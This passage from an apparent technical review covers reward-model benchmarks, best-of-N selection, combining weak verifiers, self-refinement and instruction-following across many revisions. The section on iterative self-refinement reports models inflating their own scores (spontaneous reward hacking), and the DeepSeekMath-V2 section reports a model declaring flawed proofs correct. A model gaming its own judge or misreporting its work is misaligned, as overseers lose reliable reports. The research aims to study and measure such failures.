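| Built on Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Tulu, Tulu data only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed preferences | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

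The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column. The language model scored 54.1 before training. The Llama-based reward model was the best of the 17 at choosing among responses, but training with it barely improved the language model, probably because the language model came from the Tulu family. Reward models built on Tulu and trained on similar prompts gave nearly the same result after training whether they scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark.

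The 0.87 correlation also leaves room for large exceptions among individual reward models, because it covers a very wide range of scores. For example, a reward model that scored 66.7 chose answers no better than one that scored 42.0. The test also used a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

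Benchmark scores used to be a worse guide to training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found in 2024 that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. The paper attributed this to improvements in reward models since that benchmark appeared.

### Tests from 2026

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason not to rely on pairwise accuracy alone. It tested 19 reward models and judges on research reports, most 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The reports in each group answer the same question and differ in length by at most 10%, so a preference for longer answers doesn't help. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate judge on pairs, at 91.9%, but picked the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time and the best of four 57.6%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was right on 80.6% of pairs, 83.3% of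 groups of three and 87.9% of groups of four.

The last figures are imprecise because there were only 33 groups of four, but the 138 groups of three show the same reversal. The correct choices came from AI judges with detailed scoring guides, though people with doctorates or in doctoral programs checked them.

*Reward Engine* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that use software tools. Its reward agreed with the benchmark's grader on how to rank 82% of candidate pairs on one benchmark and 81% on another. But choosing by that reward achieved only 26% and 39%, respectively, of the gain over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. Part of the gap arises because pairs that the reward scores as equal count as agreement.

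In a test with images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that the reward model that was best at choosing among 16 answers scored worst of the models compared on two recent reward benchmarks.

Scores must sometimes be comparable across prompts too. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward models to select training data from many prompts at once, and the model with the highest accuracy within prompts did not select the best data. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same prompt, but rejection sampling with a single threshold for every prompt would still face it.

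### Finding the best N from labeled answers

A developer who can grade some answers can measure the best-of-N curve directly. But choosing the N with the highest measured accuracy introduces a bias, because the highest of 64 noisy points is partly luck. Sarkar and Baichoo's method gives upper and lower limits on accuracy that hold for every N at once with 95% confidence. The developer can rule out every N whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit, and the true best N is among those that remain. Choosing the N with the highest lower limit loses at most as much accuracy as the gap between the upper and lower limits.

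For 100 questions and N up to 64, a standard design needs 192,000 generated answers to put the limits within about 3 points of the estimate, while the new method needed 79,133. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer is correct comes from differences between questions. The new method removes that part by using every question in each round. It draws two new series of answers per question and uses the differences between them to measure the remaining random variation.

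Labeling answers takes much less work than generating them. An answer needs a label only if it outscores all the earlier ones, because the best-of-N choice changes only then. If there are no ties, the kth answer outscores all the earlier ones with probability 1/k, so a series of 64 answers needs 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 labels on average, or about 4.7.

The limits apply only to the questions tested and to values of N up to the chosen maximum. Generating 79,000 answers is still expensive, so this method suits a developer setting N for a widely used product better than someone with a single difficult prompt.

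### Training on comparisons between good answers

A reward model needs to tell excellent answers from merely good ones, and its training data affect how well it can. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study training pairs whose preferred answer is the best of N samples. Suppose the rejected answer is a separate random sample. With unlimited data, their result then implies that an answer at rank u receives a score of

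(N − 1) log u + a constant

For answers at ranks 0.99 and 0.95, the scores differ by 0.04 when N = 2 and by 0.29 when N = 8. The order is right in both cases, but a reward model can learn the larger difference more reliably from limited data. But a large N also leaves fewer comparisons that link middling answers to the rest. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small one when generating answers is the main constraint.

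### Judges that reason, and repeated judgments

A language model acting as a judge can reason about an answer before giving its verdict, which seems to help most when checking the answer takes several steps. On the mathematics section of RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the Skywork reward model, although Skywork had the higher overall average.

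The judges' lead was larger on research reports. The best judge averaged 78.9% and the best ordinary reward model 63.8%, even though Liu and colleagues' judges had no special training for the task. Explicit reasoning may not explain the lead, since two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before answering, both averaged 77.8%. The reasoning version was better at picking the best of four reports but worse at ranking all four. Size may explain much of the lead, since the Qwen judges had 235 billion parameters and the largest ordinary reward model had 70 billion.

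Asking the same judge repeatedly averages out its random variation but not its consistent mistakes. Suppose a judge approves a particular wrong answer 70% of the time and a right one 60% of the time. With one judgment of each and ties broken at random, the wrong answer wins 55% of the time. With a thousand judgments of each, it wins almost every time. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma et al., 2026) gives a related argument for leaving repeated judgments out of its comparisons, and cites earlier results in which five judgments from a strong verifier typically did no better than one.

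### Combining weak verifiers

Different verifiers may make different mistakes, which gives a combination more room to improve on them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) combines up to 33 reward models and judges into one verifier, Weaver. The individual verifiers vary widely in accuracy, so Weaver gives more weight to the better ones. It turns each score into a yes or no, discards the least reliable verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.

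Agreement can reveal accuracy without an answer key. Code each verdict as +1 for right and −1 for wrong, and suppose that three verifiers make independent mistakes and that half the answers are right. The covariance between two verifiers' verdicts is then

(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

where a and b are their accuracies, averaged over right and wrong answers. Suppose the covariance is 0.24 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.12 for 1 and 3, and 0.08 for 2 and 3. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the last gives 0.36, which is (2a − 1)² for verifier 1. Its accuracy is therefore 80%, and the same calculation gives 70% and 60% for the others. This assumes that most verifiers do better than chance, since otherwise the signs could be reversed.

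FUSE, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses no answer key at all. It chooses the cut-off between yes and no for each verifier so that the mistakes look as independent as possible, estimates the accuracies, and fits a weighted combination for each question. The researchers tested it on Weaver's data, with 100 answers per question from two Llama models. The table averages their results over GPQA, MATH-500, MMLU and MMLU Pro:

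| How the answer is chosen | 70-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| Majority vote | 72.1% | 57.3% |
| Most accurate single verifier | 80.1% | 68.7% |
| Plain average of all verifiers | 83.0% | 65.5% |
| Weaver | 86.2% | 68.7% |
| FUSE | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 97.4% |

The original Weaver paper reported an average of 87.7% for Weaver with the larger model. Lee and colleagues reran the code and corrected several figures, including Weaver's accuracy on GPQA, which fell from 72.1% to 66.4%. The plain average also does much better here than in the original comparison, where it used only ten reward models and reached 69.1%. With the full set of verifiers, weighting adds about 3 points, and most of the gain comes from using many different verifiers.

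At least one of the smaller model's answers was correct 97% of the time, but no method picked a correct answer more than 70% of the time. Its verifiers were also weaker, because all of them were reward models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined score. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking answers by more than 99.9%. Such a model may do worse on questions unlike those in its training data.

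### When verifiers share mistakes

The earlier formula for correlated attempts at a question also applies to verifiers with correlated errors. If the correlation is 0.3, averaging ten equally good verifiers reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones would, and adding more can never raise that equivalent number above 3.3. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, and attributed this to shared biases on hard questions.

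In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Every group of 50 contained a correct answer, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. Choosing at random scored 52.1%, using the plain average of seven verifiers scored 51.4%, and FUSE scored 54.3%. The verifiers' scores were still correlated when the researchers looked at right and wrong answers separately, especially among four of the stronger models.

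In the second experiment, nine open models checked answers to problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most were only slightly better than chance, but their mistakes were nearly independent. A plain average raised accuracy from 53.3% to 63.8%, 4 points higher than the best single verifier, and FUSE did no better than the average. The experiments also differ in subject and difficulty, so correlation may not explain the whole difference. Still, they suggest that adding a verifier with different weaknesses can be more useful than adding another strong one that makes the same mistakes.

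### Reward models on long inputs

A reward model has to read the prompt before it can tell whether an answer fits it. If the prompt includes a hundred pages of documents or a long list of instructions, the reward model may overlook the relevant part, just as the model that wrote the answer may. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested this with Long-RewardBench, which asks judges to compare answers to questions about texts of up to 128,000 tokens. These are some of the results for pairs of answers, where guessing would score 50%:

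| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3 70B | 61.4% | 20.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after long-context training | 60.3% | 53.3% | 87.0% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from poor judgment alone, because a judge that guessed at random would do better. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often failed to state a verdict in the required format. Other judges wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Either failure would leave best-of-N without a reliable choice, but a system could detect a missing verdict and ask the judge again.

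Length did not hurt every judge. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had their highest scores on the longest texts, which suggests that those comparisons were easier in other ways. The judges tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long texts better.

The training had two stages. To get reliable verdicts for the first stage, the researchers had a strong model judge the answers using only the relevant passages, then added the rest of the text back. The second stage rewarded explanations that matched their verdicts. Some of the improvement must come from learning the format, because two ordinary reward models, which output a number and so can't get the format wrong, improved by only about 2 points. Training also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the original RewardBench, which uses short texts, from 81.5% to 78.1%.

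Even after training, Qwen3-8B ranked four answers in the correct order only 17.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing. Best-of-N needs only the top answer, so this figure understates how useful the model would be as a judge.

Long-RewardBench lengthens the source text, RewardBench 2 adds one constraint to a prompt, and the research reports test long answers. None of them measures how a reward model's accuracy changes as the number of constraints in a prompt rises from five to thirty. The low scores on single constraints make a decline plausible, but its size is unknown.

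Tang and colleagues also used their smallest trained judge to select training data. A language model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the judge picked one answer from each pair for further training. The language model then improved on a separate long-context benchmark. A reward model trained only on short texts did not provide useful guidance when it made the selections instead.

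## Whether a model can find faults in its own answer

In self-refinement, the model that wrote the draft also decides what is wrong with it and when it is good enough. The argument that this should work has three premises:

1. Recognizing a fault is easier than avoiding it.
2. The model reports the faults it recognizes.
3. The model can act on the report without creating new faults.

The first premise is true of some problems. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying. But a model's mistakes are wrong answers that it rated as likely, so whatever led it to write a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake afterwards.

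The third premise has good support for short texts. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the best recent models repaired almost every draft when a program listed the draft's faults. The support is weaker for other tasks. *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under many constraints, found that several models corrected some kinds of violation poorly even with detailed feedback, though Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the others.

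### How answer keys inflated early results

Early studies reported that models could correct their own reasoning, with gains of about 7 points on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 15 points on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to the answer key. After each answer, a program compared it with the key. If the answer was right, the loop stopped. If it was wrong, the model reviewed it and tried again. The researchers ran up to two rounds of review with the key and without it:

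| | First answer | With the answer key | Without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key prevents the model from changing right answers and lets it retry wrong ones. This amounts to oracle selection from up to three answers, which can raise accuracy even if the model never finds a fault. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If a program replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random option it hadn't tried yet, two rounds would fix half of them and raise accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. For GPT-4, random replacement would give 91%, which is higher than the model's actual result.

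Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all four cases. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems can push it towards another option.

The drops were much smaller for GPT-4-Turbo, which lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points on GSM8K with three different review prompts, or one to three questions out of 200. The study is strong evidence that these models didn't improve their reasoning without outside feedback, but weaker evidence that revision makes answers worse.

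A weak first prompt can also make revision look better than it is. In the original Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT improved markedly at writing sentences with 20–30 required words. Huang, Chen and colleagues noticed that the commenting prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they repeated the test with the original prompts, self-refinement raised success from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls to the model. When they put the fuller description in the first prompt, a single call succeeded 81.8% of the time, and self-refinement then lowered this to 75.1%.

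### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on self-correction and found the same flaws in many studies. In research on removing harmful content, for example, the first prompt often didn't ask for a harmless answer. They argue that a fair test must give the first attempt all the information the revision will have.

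After setting aside the flawed designs, the reviewers found no major study in which prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves on general tasks. Models did improve their answers when they received reliable feedback, so the reviewers identified writing the feedback as the bottleneck. They concluded that the first premise holds only where checking is exceptionally easy, such as when a model lists politicians born in New York and can check each name separately, or writes a sentence that has to contain certain words.

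Newer models correct themselves well on tasks like these. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked models to review and revise their answers with no outside information. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where checking an answer takes about as much expertise as finding it:

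| Model | SAT accuracy | Right SAT answers spoiled | HLE accuracy | Right HLE answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

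(For Gemini Pro, the SAT figures come from Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the HLE figures from Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Accuracy rose in every row, but only the SAT results show that the models could tell right answers from wrong ones. There, they fixed many wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. On HLE, four of the five models replaced more than half of their right answers with wrong ones. Their first answers on HLE were wrong so often that many of the right ones were probably lucky guesses. A model that guessed again would also fix some answers and spoil others, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model found its faults.

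Within a single benchmark, revision also tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers in each part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. The amount of reasoning a task needed also predicted the gain, with a correlation of 0.54, so a second attempt may help partly by letting the model do more reasoning.

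Reviewing its own answer can make a model less accurate on reading comprehension, where a review adds little. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested open-weight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. In a further experiment with 11 models and five review prompts, every prompt lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt did the least damage, and prompts that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Prompting a model to find faults can therefore lead it to report ones that don't exist.

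Recognizing that something is wrong is also easier than locating the mistake. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), models judged whether proofs were sound, and their average accuracy, with sound and flawed proofs weighted equally, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a verdict alone doesn't show what to change. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking system in which one agent goes through the proof piece by piece and proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real. The design relies on an earlier finding that models that can't locate a reasoning error can often correct it once someone points it out.

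### RefineBench

People often ask for revisions to essays, legal arguments and other open-ended work, which lacks the definite answers of mathematics and logic. About 10% of the queries in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations are requests for some kind of refinement. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can improve open-ended answers with and without help.

The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains. They include essay questions from South Korean universities, California bar exam questions, university mathematics and statistics, and problems from HLE. Mathematics makes up 32% of the problems, humanities and social science 19%, and law 14%. Each problem has a checklist of up to 23 yes-or-no questions, with an average of 9.9. One essay question gives seven passages and asks for an analysis of a social problem. Its checklist covers whether the answer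 identifies the problem in the first passage and whether it uses the ideas in the next four to explain it.

Some checklists came from the institutions that wrote the questions. Language models drafted the others from the problem and a reference answer, and the researchers revised them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item.

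The researchers tested 34 models over five turns, meaning a first answer and up to four revisions. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and could stop whenever it judged the answer good enough. In guided refinement, it received the checklist items that its latest answer had failed. The table gives the share of answers that passed for a selection of models:

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, alone | Fifth turn, guided |
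|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

No model working alone passed more than 31.3% of the problems, and the largest gain was 2.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With guidance, 11 of the 34 models passed more than 90%. The researchers write that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters passed more than 90% with guidance, but in their results only DeepSeek-R1 did.

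Most models stopped revising after three or four turns on average, and those that continued for longer tended to have lower scores. DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn. In the example from Lee, Kim and colleagues, the model uses its third turn to check that its earlier solution is consistent, then declares it complete without trying another approach.

Some models improved more in certain fields than the averages suggest. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0, but both gained little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 gained more in mathematics and statistics than in law.

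### Missing criteria and missed faults

The guided and unguided runs started from the same first answers and allowed the same number of turns, so the difference between them came from the feedback. The models could clearly write much better answers than they did alone, but the feedback showed them both what the graders wanted and which of those requirements the draft had failed. A model working alone had neither piece of information, because the checklist was hidden.

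A further experiment separates the two. The researchers gave two models the whole checklist during revision without marking the items they had failed:

| Model | Alone | With the whole checklist | Told the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

For both models, the checklist alone closed roughly two thirds of the gap between working alone and working with guidance, so most of the failure to self-refine on this benchmark came from lacking the criteria. The remaining 19 to 22 points are a closer measure of fault-finding, because the model had the full list of requirements and still didn't identify which ones its draft failed.

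In the water shut-off notice task, the property manager states all five requirements in the prompt. The model doesn't have to guess them, so the gap between guided and unguided revision should be much smaller than the 63 points in RefineBench. For an essay with an unstated marking scheme, asking for the scheme would probably help more than asking for another revision.

Two features of the design may make guided refinement look better than it would be in practice. Checklist items drafted from a reference answer can give away part of that answer, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the feedback and assigned the final grade, so a revision only had to satisfy the model that had criticized the earlier answer. The researchers also didn't report how well a first answer would score if the original prompt included the checklist, the comparison Kamoi and colleagues ask for.

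When models received only half of their checklist items, they fixed most of the faults they were told about but few of the others. If a user points out only some of the problems in a draft, the model is unlikely to find the rest.

### Agents that test their own work

The newest models in RefineBench date from 2025. Tests from 2026 use different tasks, often with agents that can run commands. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve computing tasks by typing commands and reading the results. For each run, the researchers recreated the agent's first complete solution, graded it with the official tests, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

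The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions. Because many first solutions were wrong, a solution that passed the agent's checks had only a 51.5% chance of being right. The agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, with individual agents ranging from 24% to 76%.

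These figures describe favorable conditions, because an agent can run its program and see it fail, which a model rereading an essay can't do. Accuracy still rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one. Running commands gives the agent new evidence, but some models have improved as much without it. In Zhang's tests, a second attempt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%, although it also made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong.

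### Whether models overlook their own mistakes

A model that misses 39% of faulty solutions may be a poor checker in general, or it may be worse at checking its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. The analysis adjusted for differences in how readily the models accept answers and how convincing their mistakes are. All six were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' mistakes. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' mistakes would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

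*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar pattern in text. For recent reasoning models, checking helped least when a model checked itself and most when the checker came from a different model family. Part of the reason may be that these models had already checked their first answers, which left less for a second review by the same model to find. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their first answers, compared with 1–2% for older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

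A model might accept its own mistakes because it favors its own work or because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) supports the second explanation. The researchers showed a model wrong answers it hadn't written. It changed the answer in 75% of cases when the wrong answer was plausible, 93% when it was less plausible, and 99% when it was unrelated to the question. The model was more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was convincing, and a model's own mistakes are likely among those it finds most convincing.

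*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) directly tests whether models favor their own answers. Four mid-range models wrote answers to prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as using only capital letters. For each draft that broke a constraint, the researchers prepared one small edit, and the program confirmed that it fixed the fault without breaking any other constraint. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation and without knowing who had written the draft.

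Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writers to 2.7 points more, so the test found no sign that models defend their own text. Of the 39 reasons the writers gave for rejecting edits, 38 were supposed flaws in the edit. Some of these objections may have been fair. For example, one writer complained that adding a required name spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the program didn't check.

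The comparison is limited because the models that judged other models' drafts varied in strictness, rejecting between 9% and 44% of the edits, and the researchers can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They also didn't test the strongest models or matters of style, where earlier studies found that models acting as judges prefer their own writing. Still, for precise instructions, the main difficulty is probably finding the fault, since models usually accept a valid correction when shown one.

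*QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, reports that a model tends to accept its own argument when it checks a proof in the same conversation where it wrote it. A common remedy is to start a new conversation for the review. In QED, separate calls to the same model avoided the problem but still missed subtle flaws, so the developers made the checking stage more independent.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and tested whether a model reviews its work better in a new conversation. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, reviews scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two GPT-5.4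 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer. Song's records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw outputs.

### Training models to report faults

The second premise, that a model reports what it recognizes, can fail because of how the model was trained. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that was first trained to write proofs, with a separate verifier's scores as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, the model tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Yet it could improve the proof when given the verifier's comments. The revised training required the model to follow each proof with an assessment by the verifier's standards. Under the new rewards, the best strategy was to find and fix as many problems as possible before finishing.

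Training can also improve the ability to recognize faults. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after practice at checking, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately and also got better at judging other models' solutions. Luo and colleagues had a small model write a first solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. Accuracy on the terminal tasks rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points for three Qwen3.5 models. Results on unaided self-correction from a model trained only to answer may therefore not apply to one also trained to check.

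### Scores that rise while quality does not

When a model judges its own drafts, its scores can become less accurate as revision goes on. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written guide and suggested changes, then a second copy rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Human readers with a background in the humanities scored the drafts using the same guide, with three readers per draft and no reader seeing more than one version of the same essay.

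When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to the human readers' scores. Its scores then rose well above the readers' and stayed high, while the readers' scores levelled off and fell in the last round. The two agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which continued to improve. After the first revision, the readers saw either no further improvement or a decline in depth, detail and style. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the readers' scores for its revisions were rising by the end.

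When a model repeatedly judges and rewrites its own essay, it can over-optimise even without a large pool of answers. Each rewrite moves the essay towards what the judge rewards, including anything the judge rewards by mistake. Because the same model writes and judges, it is likely to misread the scoring guide in the same way in both roles.

The conversation history also affected the scores. When Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. They also varied how many earlier rounds they gave the writer and the judge. When both got one round or both got three, the judge's scores rose clearly above the human scores, and the gap was larger with three. When one got a single round and the other got three, the gap was not statistically significant.

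Context length alone can't explain this pattern, because the gap was clear when both copies were given only one round and shrank when one of them was given more. Sharing a history mattered more in this experiment, although 23 essays are too few to show that the gap disappeared when the histories differed. As a simple precaution, a system that revises its own work can have the final draft scored in a new conversation that contains only the instructions and the draft.

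## Whether instructions survive a long revision history

A revision has to fix a draft's faults without breaking the constraints the draft already meets. Each round adds another draft and another comment to the model's context, so the original instructions become a smaller part of it. Poor fault-finding could also cause the failed revisions that researchers often blame on this growing history.

### What the model reads by the fourth round

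By the fourth rewrite in self-refinement, the model reads the original instructions, four drafts and four comments. For the water shut-off notice, this takes about 2,000 tokens. For a forty-page report of 20,000 words, the four drafts alone take more than 100,000 tokens, so 1,000 tokens of instructions make up less than 1% of the total.

The requirements may also have changed along the way. Suppose the property manager says after the second draft that residents no longer need to close their taps. The fourth rewrite can then go wrong in four ways:

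- **Not locating an instruction.** The model names the contractor and, if asked for its instructions, leaves out the ban on doing so.
- **Recalling an instruction without applying it.** The model correctly states that the limit is 210 words but writes 225.
- **Obeying a withdrawn instruction.** The notice still asks residents to close their taps.
- **Copying a fault.** The second draft gave the wrong hours and a comment pointed this out, but the new draft gives the same wrong hours.

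To test whether a model that stops following its instructions can still find them, researchers copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy to state them. The original conversation continues without that question, so the answer can't serve as a reminder. Repeating the instructions should help a model that can't find them, but may do little for one that can already recite them.

### How small losses compound

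Suppose a draft meets ten constraints, and each constraint survives a rewrite with probability 0.97. If the constraints break independently and the model never repairs a broken one, the chance that all ten survive k rewrites is

0.97^(10k)

Suppose a prompt has ten constraints and a model preserves each one with probability 0.97 in each rewrite, independently of the others. The probability that all ten survive is 74% after one rewrite and 40% after three. With thirty constraints, it is 40% after one and 6% after three. To keep all ten constraints through three rewrites 90% of the time, the model would need to preserve each one with probability 0.9965 in each rewrite.

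If each rewrite also restored half of the broken constraints, the chance that all ten hold after three rewrites would rise to 59%.

Constraints don't really break independently, so the estimate could be too low or too high. A careless rewrite may break many constraints at once, which concentrates the damage in fewer rewrites. If all ten always broke together, they would survive three rewrites 91% of the time. Constraints can also conflict, as when adding a phone number pushed the notice over its word limit. If a rewrite never broke more than one constraint, all ten would survive one rewrite 70% of the time and three rewrites 34% of the time.

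The loss rate can also change between rounds. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models improve research proposals over several turns. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 58% of proposals fully met every constraint after the first turn, 21% after the second and 13% after the fifth. Had the loss rate between the first two turns continued, only 1% would have done so after the fifth. Some constraints seem to break early while others hold, so extrapolating from early losses can overestimate later ones.

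### Accuracy over fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested whether 11 models keep following instructions over 50 turns. They collected 1,446 constraints from real conversations, such as avoiding pronouns, and built 1,400 conversations in which a simulated user asks a new question at every turn. A language model judged whether each answer met all the constraints in force at that point. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last, on average and for the best model:

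| How the user gives the constraints | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | 12% or less |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% fall overstates the effect of conversation length, because these conversations started with one constraint and ended with three. But once all three applied, accuracy was lower than in conversations that started with three. Requirements added between drafts may therefore be harder to follow than requirements given together at the start.

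When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. It then often fell faster than it had at the start. A long conversation doesn't seem to stop a model from obeying a recent instruction. Accuracy depends more on what comes after the instruction, including both the added text and any answers that broke the rule.

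When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software removed the oldest messages, so some models may have lost instructions simply because the messages stating them were gone. These removals can't explain the 27% fall in the last row of the table, because there the user had stated every current constraint within the previous 15 turns.

### Prohibitions and requirements

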